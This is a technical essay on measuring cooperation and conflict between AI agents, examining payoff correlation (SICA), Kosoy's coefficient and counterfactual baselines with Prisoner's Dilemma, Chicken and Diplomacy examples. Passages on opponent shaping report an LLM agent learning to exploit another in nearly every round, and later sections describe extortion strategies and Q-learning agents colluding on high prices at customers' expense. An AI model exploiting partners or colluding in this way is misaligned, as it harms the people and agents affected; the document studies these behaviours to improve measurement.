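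A variance can't be negative, so r̄ must be at least −1/(n − 1). This lower limit is −1 for two players, −0.5 for three, −0.33 for four and about −0.17 for seven. *Geometric properties of multivariate correlation in de Finetti’s approach to insurance theory* (Laurence, Wang and Barone, 2008) traces the result to a 1937 paper by Bruno de Finetti.

The average reaches the limit when the rescaled payoffs always add up to the same total. *How negatively correlated can a collection of random variables be?* gives the example of a stick broken at random into n pieces. A longer piece leaves less for the others, and if no piece tends to be longer than another, every pair of lengths has a correlation of −1/(n − 1).

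*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin et al., 2022) describes Diplomacy as a seven-player zero-sum game. Under the two most common scoring rules for draws, the players divide a single win, so their scores add up to a fixed total. If the seven powers were interchangeable, the scores of every pair would have a correlation of about −0.17, even though no power had singled out another as an enemy.

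Orner and colleagues showed participants in their Diplomacy study a display in which one pair of powers had a SICA value of −0.16 and another had 0.08. On the usual reading, the first pair is slightly hostile and the second indifferent. Compared with −0.17, the first pair is neutral and the second mildly friendly.

On real boards, the powers differ in strength and some drop out, so the neutral value varies. With three equal powers left, it would be −0.5. Researchers can allow for this by reporting each pair's correlation alongside the average over all pairs in the same state. The team's comparison with human players largely avoids the problem because it ranked the rivals on one board at a time.

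The limit also affects game harmony, which is an average over pairs when there are more than two players. Zizzo proves that constant-sum games score −1 only when there are two players. With more players, such a game can have positive harmony. Suppose one player bets against six others, who split every gain and loss equally. The 15 pairs among the six have correlations of +1, and the 6 pairs that include the lone player have correlations of −1, so the average is 9/21, or about 0.43.

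De Finetti also found that, among three payoffs, any two of the correlations limit the third. He pictured each payoff as an arrow, with the correlation between two payoffs equal to the cosine of the angle between their arrows. The three angles between three arrows add up to at most 360 degrees. If Austria and Turkey each have a correlation of −0.9 with Italy, those two angles are about 154 degrees each, which leaves at most 52 degrees between Austria and Turkey. Their correlation must therefore be at least 0.62, so a researcher who has already reported both correlations with Italy learns little from the apparent friendship between Austria and Turkey.

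### Payoffs that hardly vary

If two agents always cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, neither payoff varies, so the correlation between their payoffs is undefined. Some analysts replace undefined values with zero to keep their software running, but here that would make two agents that always cooperate look indifferent to each other.

The correlation between two agents' payoffs can be misleading when both almost always cooperate. Suppose each cooperates 99.9 percent of the time, independently of the other, and a researcher records 1,000 games. In about 14 percent of such samples, neither agent defects, so the correlation is undefined. In another 27 percent, there is exactly one defection. The data then contain 999 games with payoffs of (3, 3) and one with (5, 0) or (0, 5), so the correlation is exactly −1, the value that indicates the most conflict, even though both agents cooperated in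 all but one game.

A value function can give slightly different scores to positions that are equally good in practice. The correlation divides by the standard deviations, so these tiny differences can produce as strong a correlation as large ones. Researchers can guard against this by reporting each agent's standard deviation and setting a minimum for it in advance.

### How many simulations are enough

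A correlation from k simulations is an estimate, and another k simulations would give a somewhat different one. If the runs are independent and the payoffs are roughly normally distributed, the standard error is approximately

SE(r) ≈ (1 − r²) / √k

When the true correlation is zero, 95 percent of estimates from k runs fall within 1.96/√k of zero. That margin is 0.20 for 100 runs and 0.04 for 2,500. Distinguishing a correlation of 0.08 from zero therefore requires about (1.96/0.08)², or 600, runs.

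Even 600 runs may not be enough. If the true correlation is 0.08, about half of all samples of that size will give a smaller estimate, which won't count as different from zero. Detecting the correlation 80 percent of the time takes about 1,200 runs. Seven powers form 21 pairs, so testing each pair at the usual 5 percent level would produce about one false alarm on average if all the true correlations were zero. Dividing the 5 percent among the 21 tests makes false alarms unlikely, but an estimate of 0.08 then needs about 1,400 runs, rather than 600, to count as different from zero. Telling 0.08 from −0.17 takes only about 60 runs.

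The formula can fail badly when a rare outcome matters a great deal. In Turner's altered game, an extreme cell that players reached once in 400 games lowered the correlation to −0.47. The two payoffs are equal in every other cell, so a sample that misses the extreme cell gives a correlation of +1. A sample of 400 games has a 37 percent chance of missing it.

*Bootstrapping*, which repeatedly resamples the recorded runs and recalculates the correlation, doesn't help here. If the records don't include the extreme outcome, every new sample also gives a correlation of +1. A researcher who suspects that such outcomes exist has to search for them, for example by deliberately simulating unlikely actions and weighting the results by their true probabilities.

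Orner and colleagues checked their sample sizes in Diplomacy by repeating the whole estimate 50 times for each size k. They turned each correlation matrix into a list of numbers and compared the lists using *cosine similarity*, which is 1 when two lists are proportional. They concluded that reasonable sample sizes were enough in the states they examined, but cautioned that this depends heavily on the set-up.

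Repeating the estimate is sound, but cosine similarity can overstate how closely the repeated estimates agree. A correlation matrix has ones on its diagonal because every payoff correlates perfectly with itself. Suppose seven agents have unrelated payoffs and each matrix comes from 100 runs. If the comparison includes the diagonal, the similarity between two matrices will be about 0.94, even though every other entry is noise. The spread of each agent pair's correlation over the 50 repetitions would be more informative, and the team's procedure already produces the data for it.

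### Several rows from one simulation

The standard error formula uses the number of independent runs, but when SICA looks more than one turn ahead, each run adds several rows to the table. An agent in a strong position after one turn is usually still in one after the next, so the second row adds less information than a new run would.

Suppose a researcher simulates 200 runs of five turns each, for 1,000 rows. The two agents' utilities are unrelated, but each agent's utility has a correlation of 0.9 between any two turns of the same run. The correlation depends on the products of the two agents' deviations, and these products have a correlation of 0.9², or 0.81, between turns. The 1,000 rows then contain as much information as

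1,000 / (1 + 4 × 0.81) ≈ 236

independent rows. The standard error is about 0.065, twice the 0.032 that the formula gives for 1,000 rows.

Keeping only one row per run, such as the last, avoids the problem. To use all the rows, a researcher can bootstrap whole runs instead of single rows, which keeps each run's turns together. Repeating the entire estimate, as Orner and colleagues did in Diplomacy, also gives a realistic estimate of the error.

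### Trends during training

Suppose two agents learn in separate copies of an environment and never interact. Each agent's average payoff rises steadily from 0 to 10 over training, with independent noise of variance 1 around it. The trend has a variance of 100/12, or about 8.33. Because both agents share it, their payoffs have a covariance of 8.33. Each payoff has a total variance of 9.33, so the correlation is 8.33/9.33, or about 0.89. Adding more episodes won't lower this correlation, because the shared trend produces it.

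One remedy is to subtract a fitted trend from each agent's payoffs and correlate what remains. The fitted curve has to match the shape of the learning. If both agents improve quickly and then level off, subtracting a straight line leaves the same bend in both records, and the bends correlate. Another option is to correlate the changes in payoff from one episode to the next. If two agents' payoffs rise steadily but are otherwise unrelated, the rise adds a constant to each agent's changes, which doesn't affect the correlation, so the result is about zero.

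Removing the trend can also remove evidence of cooperation. When two agents gradually learn to hunt together in the Stag Hunt, both payoffs rise, and each agent's improvement depends on the other's. A better method is to pause training at several points, freeze both policies and run many new episodes at each point. The correlation then describes fixed policies, and the average payoffs show separately how far the agents have progressed.

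Mixing different starting states causes a similar error. Suppose two agents collect apples on two kinds of map. They average 20 apples each on a rich map and 10 each on a poor map. On either map, each agent's count has a variance of 1, and every extra apple for one agent is one fewer for the other, so the correlation is −1. If half the episodes take place on each kind of map, pooling them raises the covariance from −1 to 24 and each variance from 1 to 26, so the pooled correlation is 24/26, or about 0.92.

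Subtracting each map's average before calculating the correlation leaves only the variation within maps, as the law of total covariance implies, and brings the result back to −1. But a single figure can still obscure differences between states. If two agents have a correlation of 0.6 in half the states and −0.6 in the other half, the average is zero, although they are never indifferent. SICA with a one-turn horizon avoids both problems because every run starts from the same state with fixed policies.

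### Errors in the value function

If the errors in two agents' value estimates are independent of each other and of the true payoffs, they pull the correlation toward zero. The observed correlation is the true one multiplied by √(q₁ · q₂), where q₁ and q₂ are the shares of variance in the two agents' estimates that come from their true payoffs. If both shares are 0.8, a true correlation of 0.5 appears as 0.4.

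Errors from a single network are unlikely to be independent, since an error in evaluating a position may affect the estimates for several agents at once. Suppose the true payoffs are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1, and the errors have a variance of 0.25 and a correlation of 0.8. The estimates then have a covariance of 0.2 and a variance of 1.25, so their correlation is 0.16. Running more simulations makes the measurement of this false correlation more precise but does not remove it.

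A network's design can also determine the result. Some networks give each player a share of a fixed total. With two players, these shares have a correlation of −1 whenever they vary, even in a game where both players always want the same thing.

Orner and colleagues used the Diplomacy network from *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles and colleagues, 2020). It encodes the board and recent orders, averages the encodings, and passes the result through a small network with one hidden layer. Anthony and colleagues call the outputs "value logits". Logits are raw scores that programmers usually convert into probabilities. If the seven powers' scores are converted together, the resulting values always add up to 1.

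Even without such a conversion, the values should add up to about 1, because the network learned to predict scores that add up to 1. A win scores 1. When a human game ends in a draw, each of the n survivors scores 1/n. When a game the agents played during later training ends in a draw, each power scores its share of the supply centers.

When the powers' values add up to a constant, each power's covariances with the other six must add up to minus its own variance. Every power whose value varies therefore has a negative correlation with at least one other, even if it is at peace with all of them. This reflects real competition for a fixed total rather than an error in the network, but it is another reason not to read a mildly negative SICA value as hostility.

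The correlation also depends on the scoring rule. Suppose three powers survive with 16, 10 and 8 supply centers. If survivors split a draw equally, each gets 0.33, and moving a center from the second power to the first changes no scores. If each power instead scores its share of the centers, they get 0.47, 0.29 and 0.24, and the same move raises the first power's score and lowers the second's. The *sum-of-squares* rule that Bakhtin and colleagues describe squares each power's number of centers before calculating its share, which gives 0.61, 0.24 and 0.15. The same simulated moves can therefore give an undefined correlation under one rule and a negative one under another.

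A value function may also predict results for a different kind of play from the one being studied. Anthony and colleagues tried to improve a network that imitates humans by searching for better moves with a value function learned from human games. The resulting agent lost to every other agent except the network it was meant to improve, and they suggest that the value function may be inaccurate for games between networks. Orner and colleagues used weights from FPPI-2, a later method that trains agents on games they play themselves, so this mismatch should be smaller. Some may remain, because a search improved the moves in those training games, while SICA draws moves directly from the policy.

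A researcher can check a value function by taking a sample of the simulated outcomes, playing each one to the end many times, and comparing the average results with the function's estimates. The correlation calculated from these averages should be close to the one calculated from the estimates.

Communicate Out of Prison estimated values by playing games to the end, which can mislead when each position has only a few playouts. If the same playouts supply every agent's estimate, one lucky playout for two allies raises both of their estimates. With m playouts per position, the covariance between two estimates is the covariance between the true values plus 1/m of the average covariance between final payoffs from the same position. When m is small, the correlation between estimates largely reflects chance later in the game rather than the turn the researcher wanted to study.

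### Pearson, Spearman or mutual information

Pearson correlation detects linear trends, and Spearman correlation detects any tendency of one payoff to rise or fall with the other. Mutual information detects any dependence at all. For payoffs x and y it is

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) · log₂ [ p(x, y) / ( p(x) · p(y) ) ]

and it is zero only when the payoffs are independent. Suppose one agent's payoff is 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability, and the second agent's payoff depends on it in one of three ways:

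| Second agent's payoffs, in order | Pearson | Spearman | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 3, 4, 3, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.52 bits |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 100 | 0.72 | 1 | 2.32 bits |
| 100, 3, 2, 1, 0 | −0.72 | −1 | 2.32 bits |

In the first row, the second agent does best when the first does moderately well. This could happen if the second agent lives on what the first leaves behind, which is little both when the first fails and when it takes everything. Neither correlation detects this relationship, but mutual information does. However, mutual information has no sign, so it is the same in the second row, where the agents' interests are exactly aligned, as in the third, where they are exactly opposed. It therefore can't replace a correlation as a measure of friendliness.

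Mutual information is also harder to estimate. With continuous payoffs, a researcher usually sorts each agent's payoffs into bins, and chance makes some combinations of bins more common than others, which raises the estimate. For two unrelated payoffs with five bins each and 100 runs, the estimate averages about 0.12 bits instead of zero. Shuffling one agent's payoffs across runs many times, and recalculating the estimate after each shuffle, shows how large an estimate chance can produce.

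Spearman correlation is a Pearson correlation calculated on ranks, so the −1/(n − 1) limit also applies to it. But the split into own and cross effects works only for the covariance of the raw payoffs, so it makes sense to use Pearson as the main measure and Spearman as a check. When the two differ widely, a plot of the payoffs will usually show whether the cause is a curved relationship or a few extreme outcomes.

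### Checks to report with a payoff correlation

- The starting states, the exact policies, the number of turns and the scoring rule.
- The number of independent runs, and a 95 percent interval that treats each run as one unit.
- Each agent's average payoff and standard deviation, with undefined correlations marked as undefined.
- The number of players still active, the average correlation over all pairs, and whether the payoffs add up to a constant.
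- The results for each state separately, and how the analysis dealt with any training trend.
- Whether the payoffs are actual results or estimates, and how well any estimates match games played to the end.
- The Spearman correlation, with a plot if it differs much from the Pearson correlation.

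## Cases in which the correlation misreports cooperation

A payoff correlation can pass all of these checks and still rank agents in the wrong order. For example, suppose four pairs of agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma. In three pairs, the agents choose independently. In the fourth, a single coin toss decides whether both cooperate or both defect.

| How the pair plays | Average payoff to each | Correlation |
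|---|---|---|
| Each cooperates 90% of the time | 2.89 | −0.88 |
| Each cooperates 50% of the time | 2.25 | −0.69 |
| Each cooperates 10% of the time | 1.29 | −0.51 |
| One coin toss decides for both | 2.00 | +1 |

The pair that cooperates most earns the most and has the lowest correlation. Even if the coin were so biased that it led to mutual cooperation only once in 100 games, the correlation would still be +1, though each agent would earn only 1.02 on average, barely more than by always defecting.

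In the 90 percent pair, both agents cooperate in 81 percent of games. Each then gets 3, only 0.11 above average, so these games add 0.01 to the covariance. In another 18 percent of games, one agent exploits the other, and the exploiter's payoff is 2.11 above average while the other agent's is 2.89 below. These games contribute −1.10 to a total covariance of −1.05, so the correlation depends almost entirely on the games in which an agent defects.

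Orner and colleagues read SICA as friendliness only when a causal condition holds, but that condition doesn't prevent this mistake. All four pairs meet it, because either agent can always change the other's payoff by 3 or 4 points.

### Help that costs the helper

A simpler game shows why cooperation can push payoffs apart. Each player can pay a cost c to give the other a benefit b, and both help with the same probability p, independently. By the covariance decomposition, each player's choice contributes −bc · p(1 − p). Each payoff has a variance of (b² + c²) · p(1 − p), so the probability cancels:

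r = −2bc / (b² + c²)

When helping takes 1 point from the helper and gives the recipient 3, the correlation is −0.6 however often the players help, whether in 99 percent of games or in 1 percent. If the helper loses 2 points instead, the correlation falls to −0.92, so a larger sacrifice for the same benefit looks like greater hostility. If the helper gained a point by helping, the correlation would be +0.6. The sign depends on whether the helper gains or loses points by helping.

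In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the amount of cooperation does affect the correlation, because the cost and benefit of cooperating depend on what the other player does. When both players cooperate 90 percent of the time, the average cost is 1.9 and the average benefit is 3.1. When both cooperate 10 percent of the time, the averages are 1.1 and 3.9. The cost is closer to the benefit among frequent cooperators, which makes their correlation more negative.

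Other Prisoner's Dilemmas can reverse this order. Suppose the payoffs are 4 for mutual cooperation, 2 for mutual defection, 5 for exploiting the other player and 0 for being exploited. The correlation is then −0.51 for players who cooperate 90 percent of the time and −0.88 for those who cooperate 10 percent of the time. In any Prisoner's Dilemma, independent players whose choices vary have negatively correlated payoffs, however often they cooperate. This is because cooperating lowers a player's own payoff and raises the other's, and the joint term is never large enough to offset this.

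### One-sided exploitation

Suppose agent A always defects and agent B cooperates half the time. The outcomes are (5, 0) and (1, 1), so A averages 3, B averages 0.5, and the correlation is −1. If A always cooperates instead, the outcomes are (3, 3) and (0, 5), the averages are 1.5 and 4, and the correlation is again −1. Because correlation is symmetric, it can't be used to distinguish the case where A exploits B from the case where B exploits A.

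Language-model agents can learn this kind of exploitation. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, trained two copies of a small model, Gemma 2 2B, on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. One copy, the opponent, updated its policy after every 20-round episode. The other, the *shaper*, updated only after every five episodes, so its reward reflected how its actions changed what the opponent learned. The shaper cooperated often at first, then only as much as it needed to keep the opponent cooperating, and finally exploited the opponent in nearly every round. The shaper earned 3.96 per round and the opponent earned 0.10. When both agents were ordinary learners, they defected and earned 1.00 each.

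The exploitation is obvious from the average payoffs. If the few remaining rounds ended in mutual cooperation, the correlation would be −1, and swapping the shaper and the victim would not change it.

Their results for Chicken show another weakness of the correlation. Every pair of ordinary learners ended with one driver swerving and the other holding course. Who swerved varied between runs, so each player averaged 2.00. Across these runs, the two players' payoffs must have a strong negative correlation, even though neither player had a systematic advantage. With a shaper, the same player won every time, earning 2.98 to its opponent's 1.01, so the payoffs varied too little between runs for the correlation to show this advantage.

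These experiments show that one-sided exploitation can emerge from training on payoffs alone. They used one small model that chose between fixed action words, so they don't show how easily an agent could exploit a larger model that can negotiate.

### Retaliation and extortion

Retaliation can make payoffs rise and fall together without any goodwill. Suppose two agents have been cooperating and each plays *tit-for-tat*, copying the other's last move. Each has a 1 percent chance of defecting by mistake this turn and makes no mistakes later. The correlation between their immediate rewards is −0.92, because if only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0.

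Including future payoffs reverses the sign of the correlation. With a discount factor of 0.9, uninterrupted cooperation is worth 30 to each agent. If one agent defects by mistake, the two take turns retaliating forever, which is worth 26.3 to the agent that made the mistake and 23.7 to the other. If both defect by mistake, they keep defecting forever and get 10 each. The correlation between these utilities is 0.88. SICA would measure this correlation if its value function predicted the retaliation correctly, and the result would correctly show that a defection hurts both agents. But the agents only follow a copying rule, which requires no concern for each other.

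A repeated game also allows *extortion*. As *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* explains, Press and Dyson discovered that one player can enforce a linear relationship between both players' long-run payoffs by reacting only to the previous round. The rules that do this are called *zero-determinant strategies*. *Evolutionary performance of zero-determinant strategies in multiplayer games* gives the relationship, which for two players is

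Y = s · X + (1 − s) · l

X is the average payoff of the player using the strategy, Y is the opponent's, s is the slope, and l is the payoff each gets if both use the same strategy.

An extortioner chooses the mutual-defection payoff for l and a positive slope below 1. In our Prisoner's Dilemma, l = 1 and s = 1/3 mean that the extortioner's gain above 1 is always three times the opponent's. One strategy that enforces this cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after being exploited, 7/26 after exploiting the opponent, and 0 after mutual defection. Against three simple opponents, it gives:

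| Opponent | Extortioner's average | Opponent's average | Correlation between rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 1.00 | 1.00 | Undefined |
| Cooperates half the time | 2.56 | 1.52 | −0.65 |
| Always cooperates | 3.73 | 1.91 | −1 |

The three pairs of averages lie on a rising line, so the correlation across matches is +1. Within a match, it is negative or undefined. A researcher who correlates results from whole matches will therefore conclude that the agents cooperate perfectly, while one who correlates results from single rounds will conclude that they are in conflict.

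An agent that always cooperates gets a correlation of −1 across matches, because the more often its opponent defects, the more the opponent gains and the less the cooperator gets. *Individualistic attitudes in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma undermine evolutionary fitness* notes that players who cooperate with a fixed probability, whatever the opponent does, can also enforce a linear relationship between the two players' payoffs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this relationship is negative. Correlating whole matches therefore gives the extortioner the most cooperative score possible and the unconditional cooperator the most hostile one.

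Generous zero-determinant strategies also produce a correlation of +1. If l is 3, the mutual-cooperation payoff, and s is again 1/3, a player using the strategy gets 1.5 when its opponent gets 2.5. Unlike an extortionate player, it bears most of the loss when cooperation fails. The correlation is the same in both cases because it doesn't depend on the slope or position of a rising line.

*Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* describes laboratory experiments that paired people with computer players. Once they had learned the game, people cooperated about as often with extortionate strategies as with generous ones, so a high cooperation rate would not have distinguished the two. When the game was long enough and people knew they were playing a computer, extortion earned more than generosity. More than half of the extortionate players ended with a higher average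 payoff than mutual cooperation would have given them.

Attempts at extortion can end in mutual cooperation. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents on a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma, rewarding each agent only for its own payoff. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against randomly generated simple strategies. Nothing identified the opponent, so the agent had to work out how best to respond from the opponent's moves.

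The team split the process into stages to find out why these agents cooperated. They trained an agent to adapt to simple strategies, froze it, and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort the adaptable one. When two extorting agents trained against each other, each pushed the other toward cooperation. The team also ran two comparisons, one without the simple strategies and one in which the agents were told whom they were facing. Both ended in mutual defection.

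The resulting cooperation benefits both agents, so a measure of conduct should count it. But it is poor evidence that either would treat a weaker partner well, since these agents learned to extort a partner that merely adapted. Their payoffs could rise together throughout the last stage of training without revealing this tendency.

### Collusion without memory

Retaliation requires some memory of what the other agent did, but simpler learning algorithms can coordinate without it. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) studies two agents that use *Q-learning*. Each agent keeps an estimate of the long-run value of each action, usually picks the action with the higher estimate, and sometimes picks at random. After each round, it updates only the estimate for the action it took.

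In one version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each agent has $2 and decides whether to invest it in a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor g, between 1 and 2, and the agents split it equally. With g = 1.8, investing costs an agent $0.20 and gives the other $1.80. An agent always earns more by keeping its money, but in simulations with a high g, the agents invested most of the time, with occasional periods when both kept their money.

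The cycle begins while both agents invest and each learns that investing pays well. Each also learns from random experiments that keeping the money pays even better when the other invests, so eventually one agent switches. The other soon follows, and both agents' estimates of the value of keeping the money fall. Neither has invested often enough in the meantime to lower its estimate for investing, which still reflects the high payoffs from when both invested, so both return to investing. Banchio and Mantegazza call this link between the two agents' estimates *spontaneous coupling*, and it involves no intent to collude and no punishment.

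In *Q-learning with biased policy rules*, Compte (2023) explains why the agents' estimates move together. During the more prosperous periods, when both agents take the same action, cooperation looks better to both, because either cooperating has just brought a high reward or defecting has just brought a low one. When they take different actions, cooperation looks worse to both. Compte also finds disorganized periods, in which the agents lose coordination and must regain it before they can cooperate again.

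These shared phases can produce a strongly positive payoff correlation. Suppose that, with g = 1.8, both agents prefer investing half the time and keeping their money the other half, and that each independently takes the less preferred action in 5 percent of rounds. Each earns $2.80 on average, and the correlation is 0.72. Banchio and Mantegazza's formula predicts, however, that agents who experiment this often will prefer investing about 99 percent of the time. Each would then earn $3.51 on average, and the correlation would be −0.11, because joint defection would be so rare that the agents' separate experiments would account for most of the variation in payoffs. As in the Prisoner's Dilemma at the start of this section, the more cooperative pair has the lower correlation.

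The collusion may also be temporary. Xu and Zhao (2024), in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, prove that, for a class of games that includes the Prisoner's Dilemma, such algorithms spend almost all their time at the Nash equilibrium in the long run if they keep experimenting at a very low rate. Banchio and Mantegazza's theory assumes vanishingly small updates, whereas Xu and Zhao's proof covers updates of ordinary size. In one of Xu and Zhao's simulations, the agents ended in mutual defection even with g = 1.87, although they took much longer to reach it as g rose. Once the agents in the example with g = 1.8 settled on defection, the payoffs would vary only because of their experiments, and the correlation would be −0.22, the same as if they had settled on cooperation.

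An agent's owner may have a selfish reason to make it more cooperative. Compte added a small bias toward cooperation to one of two Q-learners in a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 2 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. Each agent averaged 1.16 without the bias. With a bias of about 4 percent, the biased agent averaged 1.45 and its partner 1.56. The bias raised both averages because it made long spells of mutual defection less likely. For competing sellers, "cooperation" means high prices, and a correlation between the sellers' profits does not account for the customers who pay those prices.

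### Which claims survive

SICA's developers can reply that most of these cases test a claim they didn't make. They say the correlation results from both the environment and the agents' policies, and compare it to *covariation of interests*, a concept from the same tradition in psychology as Kelley and Thibaut's index. On that reading, −0.88 is reasonable for the 90 percent cooperators. They already get most of the available mutual gain, and the main remaining uncertainty is who will exploit whom. The +0.88 for the tit-for-tat players is also right, because retaliation gives them a common interest in avoiding mistakes. Even an extortioner shares an interest with its victim, since both earn more when the victim cooperates.

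The correlation therefore does measure shared interests under given policies, but only interests in whatever still varies, and its sign can change with the time horizon. The jointly tossed coin also shows that the shared "interest" may be in outcomes that the policies have linked, even though each player would still gain by defecting alone.

The sign of the correlation doesn't reliably indicate whether agents are friendly or hostile. Agents that defect together 99 percent of the time can have a correlation of +1, and agents that cooperate 90 percent of the time can have a correlation of −0.88. The correlation also can't establish who helps whom or whether either agent cares about the other.

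SICA uses only the agents' utilities, so it can be computed in games where nobody could label every action as cooperative or not. Diplomacy, for example, has an estimated 10²¹ to 10⁶⁴ possible combinations of orders per turn. But relabeling cooperation as defection doesn't change the score, so in the simple helping game, agents that help 99 percent of the time get the same score as agents that help 1 percent of the time.

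SICA's agreement with human players in Diplomacy gives some support to the claim that it can rank friends and enemies. The claim is most plausible where allies gain together at a third party's expense, because helping an ally then benefits the helper too. Where helping lowers the helper's own payoff, the ranking can fail. Suppose A and B often help each other, and each time the helper loses 1 point and the other gains 3. C affects neither of them, and its payoffs vary independently of theirs. A's payoffs have a correlation of −0.6 with B's and 0 with C's, so SICA ranks C as a better friend to A than B. Using SBUE alongside SICA would correct the error by showing that B gains 3 points whenever A helps.

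## Comparing what an agent did with what it could have done

To say that B gains 3 points whenever A helps, a researcher has to know what B would have received otherwise. SBUE gives the expected payoffs for each action A might take, but doesn't specify which of those actions to compare with. The alternative behavior chosen for the comparison is called the *counterfactual baseline*. Measures that fix a baseline in advance also score A's effect on B separately from B's effect on A, so they can show that A helps B while B exploits A.

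### Between the worst and the best

Vanessa Kosoy proposed her coefficient as an answer to Turner's question about placing games between pure conflict and pure common interest. It uses both extremes of what B could have done. Keep A's strategy α as it is, and find the lowest and the highest expected payoff that B could give A. The coefficient is the position of A's actual expected payoff between the two:

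K(B → A) = ( U(α, β) − min U(α, β′) ) / ( max U(α, β′) − min U(α, β′) )

Here U is A's expected payoff, β is the strategy B actually plays, and the minimum and maximum run over every strategy β′ that B could play. The result is 0 if β is the worst of these strategies for A and 1 if it is the best.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, B can give a cooperator 3 points by cooperating or 0 by defecting, and can give a defector 5 points by cooperating or 1 by defecting. Cooperating therefore scores 1 and defecting scores 0, whichever move the other agent makes, and an agent that cooperates with probability p scores p. The pairs that cooperated 90, 50 and 10 percent of the time score 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the reverse of their order by correlation. The pair that tossed one coin for both agents had perfectly correlated payoffs. Each agent in that pair received 2 points on average, when the other could have given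 it anything from 0.5 to 4, so each scores 0.43.

Unlike the correlation, the coefficient also shows who exploits whom. If A always defects and B cooperates half the time, B scores 0.5 and A scores 0.

Rescaling A's payoffs doesn't change the score, because the scaling factor cancels. The formula doesn't use B's payoffs, so B can score 1 even in a constant-sum game, as a parent does by letting a child win at chess. A researcher can account for B's interests by restricting β to strategies that are best for B, or by requiring that the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

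In *matching pennies*, two players each show a coin, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. In equilibrium both choose at random, so A wins half the time whatever B does. The best and worst that B can do for A are then the same, and the formula divides by zero. If B instead chooses after seeing A's coin, B can decide who wins, so the best and worst differ and a selfish B scores 0.

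The second player's coefficient is also undefined in Turner's first game, because that player's choice has no effect on the first player. If the outcome is Top and Right, the first player's coefficient is 1, since Top gives the second player 100 and Bottom would give 1. In the discussion of Kosoy's proposal, one participant suggested setting undefined cases like this to 1, because B cannot act against A's interests. The counterargument is that B cannot act in A's interests either, so 0 would be just as natural. Leaving the value undefined makes more sense for measuring how B treats A, since B had no chance to help or harm A.

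A denominator close to zero is more likely to mislead readers than a denominator of zero, because the coefficient is still defined. Even if B can change A's payoff by only a hundredth of a point, the coefficient can range from 0 to 1. Researchers should also report the denominator, which measures how much B can affect A's payoff.

The coefficient still works in Turner's altered game, in which one extreme cell dominated the correlation. When the players choose Top and Right, each does the best it can for the other, and both score 1. If each makes that choice 95 percent of the time, both score 0.95.

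Extreme options can still distort the score if they are among B's own options. Suppose B has a third action in the Prisoner's Dilemma, sabotage, which it never uses but which would leave a cooperating A with −97 points. Ordinary defection, which leaves A with 0, now scores 97/100, or 0.97, because B could have done much worse to A. An extremely generous option has the opposite effect and lowers the score for ordinary cooperation. An agent with broad access to someone's computer nearly always has some disastrous option, so a researcher who uses the coefficient has to decide which options count.

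### One act or the whole game

Another participant in the discussion said the coefficient answers a different question from Turner's, which was about the incentives in a game. The coefficient rates what B did on one occasion, when A played one particular strategy. But when people call an AI system aligned with them, they mean that it would tend to act in ways that suit them across many situations. The coefficient could measure that only if the "game" were everything the system ever does and its "strategy" were its entire program. A high score would then mean little more than that the system's behavior is good for people overall, which we could have said without the formula.

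The same participant suggested a way back to the game: let B choose whatever is best for B, and see how A fares. In a constant-sum game B then always scores 0 and in a common-payoff game always 1, apart from cases where B has no influence. The three games in between give:

| Game | What is best for B | B's coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Defect, whatever A does | 0 |
| Stag Hunt | Hunt if A hunts more than 75% of the time, otherwise forage | 1 if B hunts, 0 if B forages |
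| Chicken | Swerve if A swerves less than 50% of the time, otherwise hold course | 1 if B swerves, 0 if B holds course |

(If A never hunts in the Stag Hunt, B has no influence and the coefficient is undefined.)

This gives more information about the games than game harmony does. In the Stag Hunt, players reach agreement when they trust each other and fail to when they don't. In Chicken, B's incentives favor A only when A is aggressive. But this doesn't give a single number for each game. Averaging over all of A's possible probabilities of cooperating, with equal weights, gives 0 for the Prisoner's Dilemma, 0.25 for the Stag Hunt and 0.5 for Chicken. This average ranks the three games in the same order as harmony and, like harmony, relies on equal weights.

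### What a selfish agent would have done

In *Measuring Cooperation with Counterfactual Planning*, Barnett, Wantlin and Adams (2026) define cooperation against a different baseline, the outcome that a self-interested actor would have brought about in similar circumstances. The researcher makes this comparison in the context of the other agents' behavior and specifies the period and area it covers.

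Their measure depends only on reducing the game to a single-agent problem and solving it. The usual way is to hold the other agents' policies fixed, which makes those agents part of the environment. The result is a *Markov decision process*, a stochastic game with one player, and researchers can then use standard methods to search for the policy that earns that player the most. Barnett and colleagues applied the measure to a varied pool of behaviors in several social dilemmas and predator-prey games.

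For payoff tables, a simple version of the idea is to subtract what A would have received if B had done what was best for itself from what A received given B's actual choice.

| What B does | A's payoff | A's payoff with a selfish B | Difference | Kosoy's coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma: cooperates with a cooperator | 3 | 0 | +3 | 1 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: defects against a cooperator | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
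| Stag Hunt: hunts with a hunter | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Stag Hunt: forages while A hunts | 0 | 4 | −4 | 0 |
| Chicken: swerves when A swerves | 3 | 1 | +2 | 1 |
| Chicken: swerves when A holds course | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

If A and B both cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, B's choice counts as help under both measures, but if they both hunt the stag in the Stag Hunt, it counts as help only under Kosoy's coefficient. B's choice to hunt the stag is worth 4 points to A, but a selfish B would have made the same choice.

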